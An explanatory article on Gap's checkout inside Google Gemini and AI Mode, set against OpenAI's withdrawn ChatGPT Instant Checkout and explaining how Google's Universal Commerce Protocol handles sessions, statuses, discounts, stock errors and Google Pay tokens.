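# Gap's checkout inside Google Gemini

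## Gap, Gemini and what it means to buy inside a chat

In March 2026 the American clothing company Gap Inc. announced that shoppers would be able to buy its clothes inside two Google products, the Gemini app and AI Mode, without visiting Gap's websites. Paying for a product inside an AI assistant is usually called in-chat checkout. CNBC called the deal the first of its kind among major fashion retailers, according to QOSHE's *Gap brands will soon let shoppers buy directly from Gemini* (2026). Walmart and Target already sold through Gemini by then, as The Verge's *ChatGPT and Gemini are fighting to be the AI bot* noted. Both sell plenty of clothing, so Gap was first only among fashion companies.

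In-chat checkout is part of agentic commerce, in which an AI system carries out some of the steps between finding a product and placing the order. An assistant may only point the shopper to a shop, or it may one day buy products on its own. Gap's deal falls between the two, and exactly where it falls affects who counts as the seller, what the shopper has agreed to and which sales figures can serve as evidence that the checkout works.

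### The company

Gap Inc. owns Old Navy, Gap, Banana Republic and Athleta. For the quarter that ended on 2 May 2026, Gap Inc. (2026) reported net sales of $3.5 billion. Old Navy, the cheaper family brand, brought in $2.0 billion of that. The Gap brand had sales of $796 million, Banana Republic $431 million and Athleta, which sells activewear, $270 million. The company sells its clothes through nearly 3,500 stores in about 35 countries and runs 2,477 of the stores itself.

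Online orders made up 38% of net sales in that quarter, or roughly $1.3 billion. They fell 2% from a year earlier, while store sales rose 3%. The next quarter was weaker overall, with Gap Inc. (2026) reporting net sales of $3.7 billion, down 2%, and online sales down 1%. Online orders were 35% of the total, again about $1.3 billion, according to Benzinga's *Gap Stock Surges on Q2 Earnings, New Old Navy CEO* (2026). At that level, Gap would need to sell about $13 million a quarter through an assistant to equal 1% of its online business, which is less than 0.4% of its total net sales.

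Gap also has a large loyalty programme, Encore, which it launched on 24 February 2026, a month before the Gemini announcement. Encore is a rebranding of an older scheme that had nearly 40 million active members across the four brands (Gap Inc., 2026). In May the chief executive, Richard Dickson, spoke to investors of "around 40 million customers" (Gap Inc., 2026). Members are used to getting their benefits when they log in to a Gap website. If they buy inside another company's app, they may not get those benefits, because Gap may not know they are members. Google's identity linking feature partly solves this by letting shoppers connect a store account to the assistant and receive the same member prices or free shipping there. But retailers choose which features to support, as Google's *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* explains, so some Encore benefits may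 not carry over.

### The two Google products

Gemini is Google's AI assistant, which people type or speak to in an app or on a web page. Google also uses the name for the AI models underneath. AI Mode is the conversational version of Google Search. It gives users a written answer instead of a page of links and lets them ask follow-up questions.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This monthly count rose by 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). It includes people who open the app for any purpose, so it sets an upper limit on Gap's possible audience there but doesn't show how many of them shop.

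AI Mode is harder to assess because it is becoming less distinct from the rest of Search. By July, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) was describing "one seamless search experience" made up of AI Mode and AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above ordinary search results. After the October results, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) went further and described AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as becoming one product. If that is right, a "buy" option in AI Mode will end up close to where people already search for clothes, and shoppers may come across it without choosing to consult an AI assistant.

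*'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (Kanchwala) also reports Pichai's claim that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. Someone who once typed "black jeans" may now add that they should suit a tall person, cost under $60 and look decent in an office. This detail is useful to a clothing retailer, which would have to guess most of it from clicks on its own website.

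### From the search box to the parcel

If that shopper buys a pair of Gap jeans in the ordinary way, the purchase begins with a search on Google or Gap's website. A result leads to a product page with photographs, colours, a price and a size chart. The shopper picks a size and puts the jeans in a cart, where the site adds up the order and applies any discount code. At the payment step, the shopper enters an address and a card number, sees the tax and shipping charge, and confirms. Then a warehouse packs the jeans and a carrier delivers them.

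With in-chat checkout everything up to and including payment can happen inside the assistant, and only the last step stays where it was.

| Step | Ordinary online purchase | Purchase inside Gemini or AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Search engine or the retailer's website | The conversation |
| Product page | The retailer's website | A product display in the conversation |
| Cart | The retailer's website | The conversation, if the shopper needs a cart at all |
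| Payment | The retailer's website | A checkout screen inside the assistant |
| Delivery | The retailer and its carrier | The retailer and its carrier |

Shoppers buy within Gemini without being redirected to Gap's website, and Gap handles shipping and other logistics, according to the trade magazine Chain Store Age. Instead of a static size chart, Gap plans to offer personal size recommendations in the conversation, using a system from the company Bold Metrics.

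On its own website, Gap decides how the jeans look, what appears next to them and which details come first. When the product page moves into a chat, the assistant has to assemble its display from data. Much of that data comes from the product feed, a structured file of items, prices, sizes and stock that a retailer sends to a platform. Each combination of colour and size usually needs its own entry, so one style of jeans in three colours and twenty sizes needs sixty. If the feed is out of date, the assistant may recommend a size that sold out that morning. If it leaves out leg length, the assistant has less to go on when the tall shopper asks. In the March announcement, Gap Inc. (2026) spoke of making its brands appear "accurately and transaction-ready" in AI conversations, and a good part of that is keeping this data complete and current.

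Every sale has a merchant of record, the business that is legally the seller and is responsible for the order, refunds and tax. On Gap's website, that is Gap. It is less obvious inside Gemini, where shoppers see Google's name at the top of the screen and may turn to Google if their jeans arrive in the wrong size. Gap appears to be the merchant of record there too, with Google providing the place where the sale happens, because Gap wrote of customers buying products "from Gap" and still handles the logistics. The logistics alone don't settle the question, since a marketplace can be the legal seller of goods that another firm packs and ships.

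### Who presses the button

An assistant can take part in a sale in three quite different ways, and press coverage often runs them together.

In the simplest case, called an AI-referred visit, the assistant recommends the jeans and links to Gap's website, where the shopper buys as usual. For Gap, this is much like a visit from a search engine. The retailer still controls the product page, cart and payment, and it keeps the record of what the visitor looked at before buying or leaving.

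In Gap's deal with Google, by contrast, the shopper asks for suggestions, sees a product from one of Gap's brands and presses "buy" without leaving the conversation. The Verge describes an option to buy that appears beside the product, which the shopper has to select. The article's statement that the deal lets Gemini purchase clothes "on your behalf" therefore makes the assistant sound more independent than it is. Gap's statement that customers will be able to buy "while using and searching in AI Mode" also suggests that they are present and approve the order themselves.

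Google gives merchants two ways to build such a checkout under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that assistants and retailers' systems use to exchange orders. The default is native checkout, in which the merchant connects its checkout logic directly to AI Mode and Gemini. Specific merchants approved by Google can instead use an embedded checkout, which displays the retailer's own checkout in a frame inside the assistant. Google aims this option at shops with elaborate branding or complicated orders. In both, the shopper decides whether to buy.

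The remaining possibility is that the agent buys by itself, following an instruction its user gave earlier. A shopper might tell it on Monday to order the black jeans, in a particular size, as soon as they cost less than $40. On Thursday the price drops and the agent places the order while the shopper is at work. The shopper approved a rule rather than the specific order, which matters most when something goes wrong. If the agent picks a slightly different cut, or shipping takes the total over $40, the parties can disagree about whether the instruction covered the order, and the shop and the bank both need proof of what the shopper authorised. These problems don't arise in the same form when a person looks at a price and presses a button. Gap's March announcement did not promise purchases of this sort, although it used the term "agentic commerce", which is broad enough to include them.

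The difference between a link and a purchase in the chat also affects how a retailer counts. Online shops usually judge a source of visitors by its conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, and by revenue per visit, which is total sales divided by the number of visits. Take a website with 1,000 visits and 30 orders of $60 each. Its conversion rate is 3% and its revenue per visit is $1.80. Now let five of those thirty buyers complete the same orders inside Gemini instead. The website has 995 visits and 25 orders, so its conversion rate drops to about 2.5% and its revenue per visit to about $1.51, although the company has sold exactly as many jeans as before. (The numbers are invented, but the effect is general: in-chat checkout tends to remove the visitors who were readiest to buy.)

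Figures on AI-referred visits therefore do not measure in-chat checkout. An assistant may send a retailer many eager customers while hardly anyone pays inside the chat, and the reverse is also possible. The data that Gap Inc. published on 4 December 2026, after the Black Friday weekend, concern traffic from AI platforms to its American websites, so they do not measure checkout inside Gemini.

### The earlier agreement with Google Cloud

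Gap was already working with Google before the checkout deal. On 9 October 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Google Cloud (2025), which sells computing, data storage and AI tools to other businesses. The announcement included no price or end date. Gap planned to use AI tools to speed up the design, planning and pricing of clothes, to personalise shopping and marketing (partly through better recommendations), and to help employees make decisions and carry them out. The products included the Gemini models, Vertex AI, which is a platform for building applications on such models, and BigQuery, which stores and analyses large amounts of data. Gap was also using Google's advertising business to place and tune its ads.

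That announcement did not mention selling clothes inside the Gemini app. The closest it came was a promise of "hyper-personalized shopping", which could just as well describe Gap's own websites. The two deals are linked through Gap's data systems. When Gap presented the checkout plan in March, it said that it had rebuilt its digital systems on "unified Google Cloud data". That probably helps, because an assistant that takes orders for four brands needs prices, sizes and stock in a consistent form, and a company that keeps this data in separate systems for each brand would have to reconcile it first.

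That does not show that the first agreement was necessary for the second. UCP is an open standard, and Google has been working to bring in retailers of all sizes through Merchant Center, its tool for managing product listings, with Salesforce and Stripe among the partners. A retailer can take part without renting computing from Google. The cloud agreement probably sped up the work for Gap, and it certainly gave the two companies' engineers and managers a reason to talk.

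The relationship has continued to widen. Kelly (2026) reported in *Gap Inc. plots AI-led marketing modernization effort* that Gap announced a marketing overhaul in June 2026 that draws on Google Cloud and two other firms, Zeta Global and Publicis Sapient. Google therefore supplies Gap with data systems and advertising, and now with a place to sell. The checkout is a fairly small part of all this. When Dickson described the company's technology to investors in May, he put the most weight on tools for deciding which clothes to design, buy and restock. He gave the Gemini partnership part of one sentence, as a way of "extending discovery", and did not mention checkout.

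## September 2025 to March 2026: OpenAI tries checkout in ChatGPT and pulls back

On 29 September 2025, six months before Gap's announcement, OpenAI launched a similar feature in ChatGPT called Instant Checkout. It put a "Buy" button beside some of the products that ChatGPT suggested, for both free and paying users in the United States. The first sellers were American shops on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. OpenAI promised in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that more than a million merchants using Shopify's online shop software would follow soon, including the clothing brands Skims, Spanx and Vuori.

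Before the new button, ChatGPT could suggest products, but shoppers had to follow a link and pay on the shop's own website, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*. With the button, merchants owed OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase, which gave it a way to earn money from its 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing. Kahn also saw a threat to Google, which makes most of its money by sending people to other companies' websites.

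At launch, OpenAI did not say how large the fee was. In January 2026 The Information reported that Shopify merchants would pay 4%, and PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* attributed the figure to a Shopify spokesperson. That is $2.40 on a $60 pair of jeans, on top of Shopify's usual charges. Selling through Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot carried no such fee at the time, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026). Large sellers such as Walmart may have negotiated other terms.

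OpenAI said that the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT recommended. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly on whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. This gave a shop that resells other companies' trainers a reason to join. A company like Gap had less reason to, because it mostly sells its own brands and few other merchants sell the same items.

Walmart (2025) announced on 14 October that its customers would also be able to "simply chat and buy" in ChatGPT. With Etsy, Shopify and the largest American retailer signed up, Instant Checkout seemed to have plenty of merchants.

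### How the Agentic Commerce Protocol works

The button relied on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe and published on the same day. Any merchant or rival assistant may use it. Michelle Fradin, a product lead for ChatGPT, told Goldman (2025), in *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping*, that the aim was to make adoption easy for merchants, even if competitors benefited. (Google and its partners published their own standard, UCP, a few months later.)

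If a shopper asks ChatGPT for a present for someone who collects ceramics, ChatGPT can show a $48 vase with its price because the merchant has already sent OpenAI a product feed. Fradin said that products were most likely to appear when their feed was detailed and current, and that some brands were supplying more detail than they published on their own websites.

When the shopper decides to buy, ChatGPT sends the item and quantity to the merchant's system. That system opens a checkout session, a record that the merchant keeps and updates until the shopper places or cancels the order. Every reply from the merchant includes the cart's current items, total and delivery options, so that the assistant can display them "without guessing", as the Agentic Commerce Protocol website puts it. If the shopper switches to faster delivery, ChatGPT sends an update and gets a new total back. The merchant's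 system can also refuse a change that breaks its rules.

The shopper therefore sees the feed's information first but pays the price set by the checkout session. If the feed is out of date, the shopper learns only after deciding to buy that the vase costs $55 or has sold out.

The shopper then confirms the order, address and payment method, and Stripe issues a Shared Payment Token, an encrypted stand-in for the card. The token works only for one merchant and one cart total, so a thief who intercepted it could not spend it at another shop. ChatGPT passes the token to the merchant, who can accept or decline the order and can charge the card through Stripe or another payment company. The merchant then has to create the order in its own system and send back a confirmation.

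The merchant remains the merchant of record throughout. Its name appears on the shopper's card statement, and it handles refunds and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a dispute), as OpenAI told developers in *Agentic commerce in production*. It also remits the sales tax and ships the vase. OpenAI passes messages between the two sides and collects its fee.

At launch, a shopper could buy only one product at a time, although OpenAI said carts with several items would come next. The Agentic Commerce Protocol seems to have already supported such carts, since a session in its specification contains a list of items. This suggests the limit came from OpenAI's product and the work of connecting it to each shop.

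### What went wrong

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. It had lasted a little over five months. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) cites a March report in The Information that OpenAI's staff had realized people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there.

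OpenAI had advertised more than a million merchants, but very few had joined. On 3 March Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. The Keyword later reported that about twelve merchants were using Instant Checkout. The Shopify figure covered several assistants, including Google's, so the number in ChatGPT may have been lower.

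A shortage of sellers can't be the whole explanation, though. Etsy had millions of items available from the start, but a spokesperson told Modern Retail that the company had not seen a large volume of sales from Instant Checkout. Etsy still valued the visitors that ChatGPT's recommendations sent to its own website.

Product data was another difficulty. Prices and stock change all day, and OpenAI had to keep the details of millions of items from many shops consistent and current. Search Engine Land reported that Leigh McKenzie of the marketing software company Semrush called this "a decade-scale problem" that Google had already solved with Merchant Center. Semrush owns Search Engine Land and sells services in this field, and McKenzie was commenting from outside OpenAI. The Keyword also named real-time synchronisation as an obstacle. Neither account gives an error rate, which makes it hard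 to judge how often shoppers ran into a wrong price or a missing size.

Instant Checkout also lacked much of what retailers expect from an online shop. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail it would need features including live stock levels, coupons, a link to the retailer's loyalty programme and collection from stores. Modern Retail concluded in March that Instant Checkout "never got there". These features are ordinary parts of a sale for a clothing chain with a loyalty programme as large as Gap's.

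Some retailers were uneasy about giving up the checkout at all. On its own website, a shop can show matching trousers to a customer who came for a shirt. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer selling single items through someone else's app risks becoming "a commodity-based business". OpenAI gave a milder explanation in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), writing that the first version had not offered merchants enough flexibility.

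Shoppers' habits probably also mattered. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports a March 2026 survey of adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used AI tools to get answers. Their most common uses were asking general questions and researching products, and the least common was buying something inside the tool. This fits what OpenAI's staff reportedly noticed, but most of these people could buy from hardly any shops inside a chat, so the survey can't show what they would do with a better selection.

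### Walmart's conversion rate

The only specific figure from a large retailer came from Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of product, design and AI. In an interview that WIRED published on 18 March 2026, he said that the conversion rate for purchases completed inside ChatGPT was about a third of the rate for those that sent the shopper to Walmart's website.

Walmart offered roughly 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025, according to Goodwin's Search Engine Land article *Walmart*. OpenAI withdrew the feature in early March, so the test lasted at most four months, including the Christmas shopping season. In January, a Walmart executive still described the ChatGPT arrangement as being in its "very early days" (Fortune, 2026).

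Danker compared products that Walmart sold inside the chat with products that shoppers had to click through to buy. As far as the published accounts show, Walmart did not offer the same product both ways to randomly chosen shoppers, so the difference could come partly from the products. PPC Land reported that vitamin and protein supplements were among the best sellers in the chat, especially with people who had asked ChatGPT about weight-loss drugs. Car supplies, beauty, home management, hardware and tools together made up more than half of the orders. Clothing is not on that list, so the result is weak evidence about how people would buy jeans.

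The two conversion rates may also count different things as a visit. A shopper who clicks through to Walmart's website has already shown some interest, whereas a shopper who sees a "Buy" button in a chat may only have asked a question. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a product with a link, 300 click and 9 buy, so 3% of the website visits end in a purchase. Another 1,000 see a similar product with a "Buy" button, and 10 buy it. If Walmart divides by everyone who saw the button, the conversion rate in the chat is 1%, a third of the website's, although the button sold one more item. Modern Retail, Goodwin and PPC Land all relayed the ratio without the numbers of visits and orders behind it, so readers can't rule this out.

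Danker blamed the single-item checkout. He told WIRED that customers were afraid of getting "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one", and that many already had other things in their Walmart cart. This is plausible, and one detail in PPC Land's account supports it. Items that sold well in the chat tended to be expensive enough to avoid the extra charges Walmart adds to small orders, so the cost of buying one thing at a time probably put people off. But shoppers may also have been unwilling to give OpenAI their card details, or may have preferred a website that already had their address. The ratio combines all of these effects, and a checkout that accepts a full cart would remove only the first.

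The figure is good evidence that this version of in-chat checkout disappointed Walmart, which called the experience "unsatisfying" and changed course. It doesn't establish that people buy less whenever payment happens in a chat, and Danker had a replacement to promote, so PPC Land went too far in treating the figure as a benchmark for companies planning to sell through AI assistants.

### Sparky moves into ChatGPT

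The replacement was Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, which already worked in Walmart's app. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that Walmart was bringing its service into ChatGPT as an app, first in web browsers and then on phones. A shopper who finds a product in ChatGPT moves into a Walmart environment within the same window, logs in to a Walmart account and pays through Walmart's system.

The main practical change is that Walmart synchronises the cart across its website, its app and ChatGPT. Someone can add peanut butter on a phone on Monday and a birthday present in ChatGPT on Thursday, then pay for both together. The shopper's loyalty benefits also carry over. Walmart decides what else to show before the shopper pays, which it could not do with a bare "Buy" button.

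Walmart had good reason to stay in ChatGPT. Danker said ChatGPT was bringing in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because its heavy users were not typical Walmart shoppers. David Guggina, Walmart's chief executive for the United States, has said that people who use Sparky spend about 35% more per order than other shoppers. Sparky may not be the reason, since people with a long shopping list or a complicated project may be more inclined to ask for help. Danker conceded that Sparky was slow and often gave weak answers.

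Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that before the launch, Danker expected Sparky to create "additive" online sales activity with ChatGPT. Walmart also planned to add Sparky to Gemini in April. It was already selling there through Google's checkout, so it was willing to try more than one arrangement with the same assistant.

### OpenAI turns to product discovery

OpenAI kept product search, the part of ChatGPT shopping that people were using. The 24 March update added more pictures, tables that compare products side by side, and the option to upload a photograph and look for similar items. Merchants would use their own checkouts. OpenAI extended ACP so that merchants could send it product feeds and promotions even if they took no orders through ChatGPT. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Best Buy and several other large chains had already connected.

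Shopify found a similar compromise. It told merchants on 11 March that buyers would soon be able to complete purchases "inside ChatGPT", as Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reported. Unlike with Instant Checkout, ChatGPT opens the merchant's own online store in a browser window within the app, and the shopper pays there. Shopify switched the feature on by default, which avoided the slow process of signing up merchants one at a time.

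Lowe's and Instacart also built apps for ChatGPT, as Walmart had. Their apps help people choose products, then send them to the companies' own websites to pay. According to Forrester, this became the usual pattern, even though ChatGPT apps can take payments. As a result, OpenAI gave up a fee on each sale, and advertising became a more important way for it to earn money from shopping. It had begun testing ads in February and required each brand to commit at least $200,000.

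Gap announced its Gemini checkout the same week OpenAI explained its retreat. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* covered both and called Gap's plan an early test of whether shoppers' behaviour would change.

### ChatGPT shopping in late 2026

By November 2026 OpenAI was working on both discovery and payment. On 10 November it introduced Business Hub, where verified companies can manage their ChatGPT listings, including catalogues, prices and availability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). Some American online businesses can also set up an agent that answers customers' questions about their products.

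Three days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called "dots", pay for things on a user's behalf. According to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, called it "the next step" after helping people find products. At first only American adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro can use it, a small part of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

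ChatGPT Wallet removes the need to connect each merchant to a special checkout, which had held Instant Checkout back. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, then approves them with a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). American Express, Mastercard or Visa then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, which a shop can process much like any other card. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI stressed that businesses could accept these payments with their existing systems. OpenAI takes no cut for now.

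OpenAI expects that users will eventually let their agents buy things within limits on spending, product categories or time, instead of approving each order themselves. Danker had doubted in March that shopping would ever become fully automatic, because people enjoy buying things like clothes.

The more immediate obstacle is that sellers may block agents. Some websites block automated visitors unintentionally, and fraud checks may reject an agent's legitimate order. Other companies block agents deliberately. Amazon does not let them buy on its platform, and United Airlines said two days before Wallet's launch that it would stop them from booking tickets.

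## January 2026: Google's protocol and how a purchase passes through it

Google published the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) on 11 January 2026, while Instant Checkout was still running in ChatGPT. In *Under the Hood*, Handa and Gupta (2026), two of Google's commerce executives, write that Google developed the standard with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and that more than 20 other companies endorsed it. Etsy, Shopify and Walmart had already signed up with OpenAI, and the endorsers included Stripe, OpenAI's partner in the rival Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). These companies evidently wanted to be in both systems. The UCP website now also lists Gap as an endorser.

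The standard addresses a problem of numbers. Without one, every shop has to build a separate connection to every assistant, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, describes. A thousand shops and five assistants would need 5,000 connections. If they all use the same standard, each shop and each assistant builds its side once, which makes 1,005 pieces of work. (The numbers are invented, and in practice every connection still needs some testing and adjustment.)

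ACP was meant to solve the same problem and was already more than three months old. In *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, Pichai (2026) said Google was adding another protocol because the industry needed one that worked globally and allowed for the nuances of shopping. For example, a retailer could offer a new-member price on a suitcase or suggest packing cubes at checkout. Retailers had missed such features in Instant Checkout. Still, a shop that wants to take orders through both protocols has to support both, which brings back some of the work that a common standard is supposed to remove.

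### The retailer's profile

Before any shopper asks for a product, the retailer publishes a profile, which is a machine-readable file, at a fixed address on its website, the domain name followed by `/.well-known/ucp`. The profile lists the version of UCP it uses, the functions it supports, the payment methods it accepts and the address for requests. It also contains public keys, which let an assistant check that a message came from that retailer.

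In UCP, functions such as checkout and order tracking are called "capabilities". Discount codes and delivery options are "extensions", which add to a capability and cannot work without it.

The assistant also has a profile and sends the profile's address with every request. The retailer compares the two profiles and uses only the features they share. In the sample profiles in the January UCP specification, the shop supports checkout, delivery options and discounts, while the assistant supports checkout, delivery options and order tracking. Together they can process an order and offer a choice of delivery, but a shopper couldn't enter a discount code in the assistant, even though the shop accepts them.

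In principle, any assistant with a profile can approach any retailer without registering first. For Google's own products, however, retailers need a Merchant Center account with eligible products and must fill in an interest form. In October 2026, Google still had to select American merchants before they could choose their checkout options, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*.

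### From "Buy now" to the front door

Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, a guide for retailers' developers, describes what happens when a shopper presses "Buy now" in the version of checkout that Google displays itself. Google sends the retailer the item numbers, the quantities and the shopper's city, state and ZIP code. The item numbers must match those in the retailer's product feed.

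The retailer then opens a checkout session and replies with the product names, prices, delivery options, estimated tax and total. It also sends the payment methods it will accept for the order, along with links to its terms and privacy policy. The session expires after six hours unless the retailer sets another limit.

When the shopper picks a different address, Google sends an update, and the retailer recalculates the shipping and tax. An update replaces the whole session, including the parts that have not changed. Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, the documentation of its own UCP checkout, warns developers that any field they leave out disappears. For instance, an assistant that sends a new delivery address but omits the order's campaign data deletes the record of where the sale came from.

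Google holds back the shopper's name, street address, email and phone number until the shopper presses "Pay with GPay". It then sends these details, and the retailer recalculates once more. If nothing is missing, Google submits the payment. If a shopper abandons the checkout before pressing the button, the retailer has a ZIP code and the chosen item, but no email address for sending a reminder. Shops can ask for an email address much earlier on their own websites.

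After an order goes through, the retailer returns an order number and a link to the order on its own website, and it has to send a confirmation email. If both sides support order tracking, the retailer also reports later events to the assistant. It signs these reports so the assistant can reject forged ones. In a sample order on the UCP website, a carrier delivers a suitcase to the front door, and a day later the retailer refunds $265.50 because the suitcase is defective.

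### Six statuses and one way out of the chat

Throughout the purchase, the session has a status that the assistant uses to decide what to do next. Only the retailer can set it. UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines six possible statuses.

| Status | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong, such as the street address | The assistant tries to fix it, if necessary by asking the shopper |
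| `requires_escalation` | The retailer needs something that it cannot get through the assistant | The shopper continues on the retailer's website |
| `ready_for_complete` | The session contains everything the order needs | The assistant can submit the order |
| `complete_in_progress` | The retailer has accepted the submission and is processing it | The assistant waits and checks again |
| `completed` | The order exists, and the session can no longer change | The retailer sends a confirmation |
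| `canceled` | The session has expired or become invalid | The shopper has to start a new one |

The shopper has to leave the chat when the status is `requires_escalation`. The retailer must then supply a link, which should open its website with the order as the shopper left it. The retailer may need information that its connection to the assistant can't collect, such as a delivery slot, or the order may be complete but need the buyer's personal approval under the retailer's rules. UCP gives the example of a shop that requires extra verification for orders over $500. If the same order also contains a badly formatted phone number, the assistant should correct it before sending the shopper to the website.

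In the January version, a bank could also interrupt a purchase to verify the cardholder. This caused an escalation, and the assistant had to open the bank's page in a window before trying the payment again. Some product warnings, such as a notice that a food contains nuts, must appear right beside the product. An assistant that can't display them that way must send the shopper to the retailer's website.

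An assistant may also use the link when nothing has gone wrong, and some retailers prefer to take payment themselves. Shopify describes its UCP checkout as a way for agents to prepare an order and refer buyers to the merchant's website to finish it. In an example from its documentation, a new checkout for two sweaters returns `requires_escalation` even though it already includes the buyer's email and address. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google's Universal Cart, which was reaching American users in October 2026, also allows a one-way handoff to the shop as an alternative to checkout inside the cart. A retailer can therefore support UCP without offering in-chat checkout, so it isn't possible to tell how many shops sell inside a chat by counting those that have adopted the protocol.

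The status `complete_in_progress` helps prevent double payments. If the connection fails just after the assistant submits an order, the retailer may or may not have received it, and submitting it again might charge the shopper twice. UCP requires the assistant to look up the current state of the session first. If that doesn't show whether the retailer received the order, the assistant may repeat the identical request with the same idempotency key, a unique code that lets the retailer recognise a duplicate.

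### An invented order

In this example, a shopper buys a pair of jeans for $69.95 and a T-shirt for $24.95. The prices, discount, shipping charge and tax rate are invented. UCP expresses American prices in whole cents, so the jeans are listed as 6995 and the T-shirt as 2495.

Shipping costs 700, and the retailer charges 8% tax on the goods. Before any discount, the goods cost 9490 and the tax is 759, so the total with shipping is 10949. The shopper then enters a code for 20% off. The assistant sends the code to the retailer in an update, and the retailer sends back new figures.

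| Entry | Cents | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Subtotal | 9490 | 6995 + 2495 |
| Discount | −1898 | 20% of 9490 |
| Shipping | 700 | Fixed charge |
| Tax | 607 | 8% of 7592, the price of the goods after the discount, rounded |
| **Total** | **8899** | 9490 − 1898 + 700 + 607 |

The discount is $18.98, but the total falls by $20.50 because the tax also falls by $1.52. An assistant that subtracted only the discount from the old total would have quoted $90.51, which is $1.52 too much. Real orders are harder to calculate because tax rules differ between states and some promotions exclude certain items.

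UCP avoids such errors by leaving the arithmetic to the retailer. The assistant must show the main entries in the order the retailer sent them, without merging or hiding any. It may add them up as a check, but it may not display its own figures. If the sum is wrong, it must not complete the order automatically and should either reject the checkout or ask the shopper to review it on the retailer's website.

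UCP's current rules require a negative number for discounts, as in the table, but the launch post used a positive one. In that post, Handa and Gupta applied a 10% code to a $35 bouquet and listed the discount as 350, with a total of 3150. Adding the price and discount as listed gives 3850, so the example would fail the check that UCP now describes. A developer who had copied it would have had to correct the sign.

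The order also assumes the retailer and the assistant both support discount codes. Google's sample sessions include only checkout and delivery options. They do allow negative amounts, so a sale price or automatic promotion should be easier to offer in Gemini than a code the shopper has to type.

### When the size has sold out

Now suppose another customer bought the last pair of these jeans after the retailer sent out its product feed, so Gemini still shows the size as available. When the shopper presses "Buy now", the retailer's system finds the T-shirt in stock but not the jeans. It returns the session as `incomplete`, with the error `out_of_stock` attached to the jeans.

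UCP recommends that retailers mark this error as recoverable, which means the assistant should help the shopper find a way around it. If the shopper accepts another size, the assistant changes the item number, because each size has its own. The total stays at 8899 if the price is the same. If the shopper drops the jeans and keeps the T-shirt, the retailer takes 499 off for the code and adds 700 for shipping and 160 for tax, for a new total of 2856. The shopper is then paying $7 to ship a $19.96 T-shirt and may well give up.

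If both items are out of stock, the retailer has nothing to put in a session and reports an unrecoverable error. It can add a link to its website, where the shopper can look for something else.

The jeans might also sell out while the shopper is looking at the payment screen. The retailer can then answer the final submission with `incomplete` and not charge the card, since Google tells retailers to start processing payment only after that submission arrives. UCP's checkout operations let an assistant create, read, update, complete or cancel a session, but none of them reserves stock, so each retailer has to decide whether to hold the last pair for an open session. Holding it for the full six hours would be expensive during a sale, when many people open a checkout and never finish.

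### How Google Pay passes on the card

UCP can work with various payment services, such as Shopify's Shop Pay. Each service needs a payment handler, a set of technical rules for obtaining and passing on the shopper's payment details. Google's own checkout uses Google Pay, with cards that shoppers have saved in Google Wallet. The retailer doesn't need a Google Pay button on its website, but its payment processor must accept Google Pay's tokens, according to PPC Land's *Google's UCP checkout help page is finally here*.

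For the invented order, the retailer's reply lists its payment processor and the cards it accepts. Google's checkout passes these details and the price to Google Pay. Google Pay shows the shopper a payment sheet and, after the shopper confirms, produces a token containing the encrypted card details. Google's checkout sends the token to the retailer, which forwards it to the processor. The processor decrypts it and charges $88.99.

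In the usual arrangement, only the processor can decrypt the token (Google, 2026). Retailers can choose to receive and decrypt card data themselves, but they then face far stricter obligations under the card industry's security rules, and Google generally advises against it.

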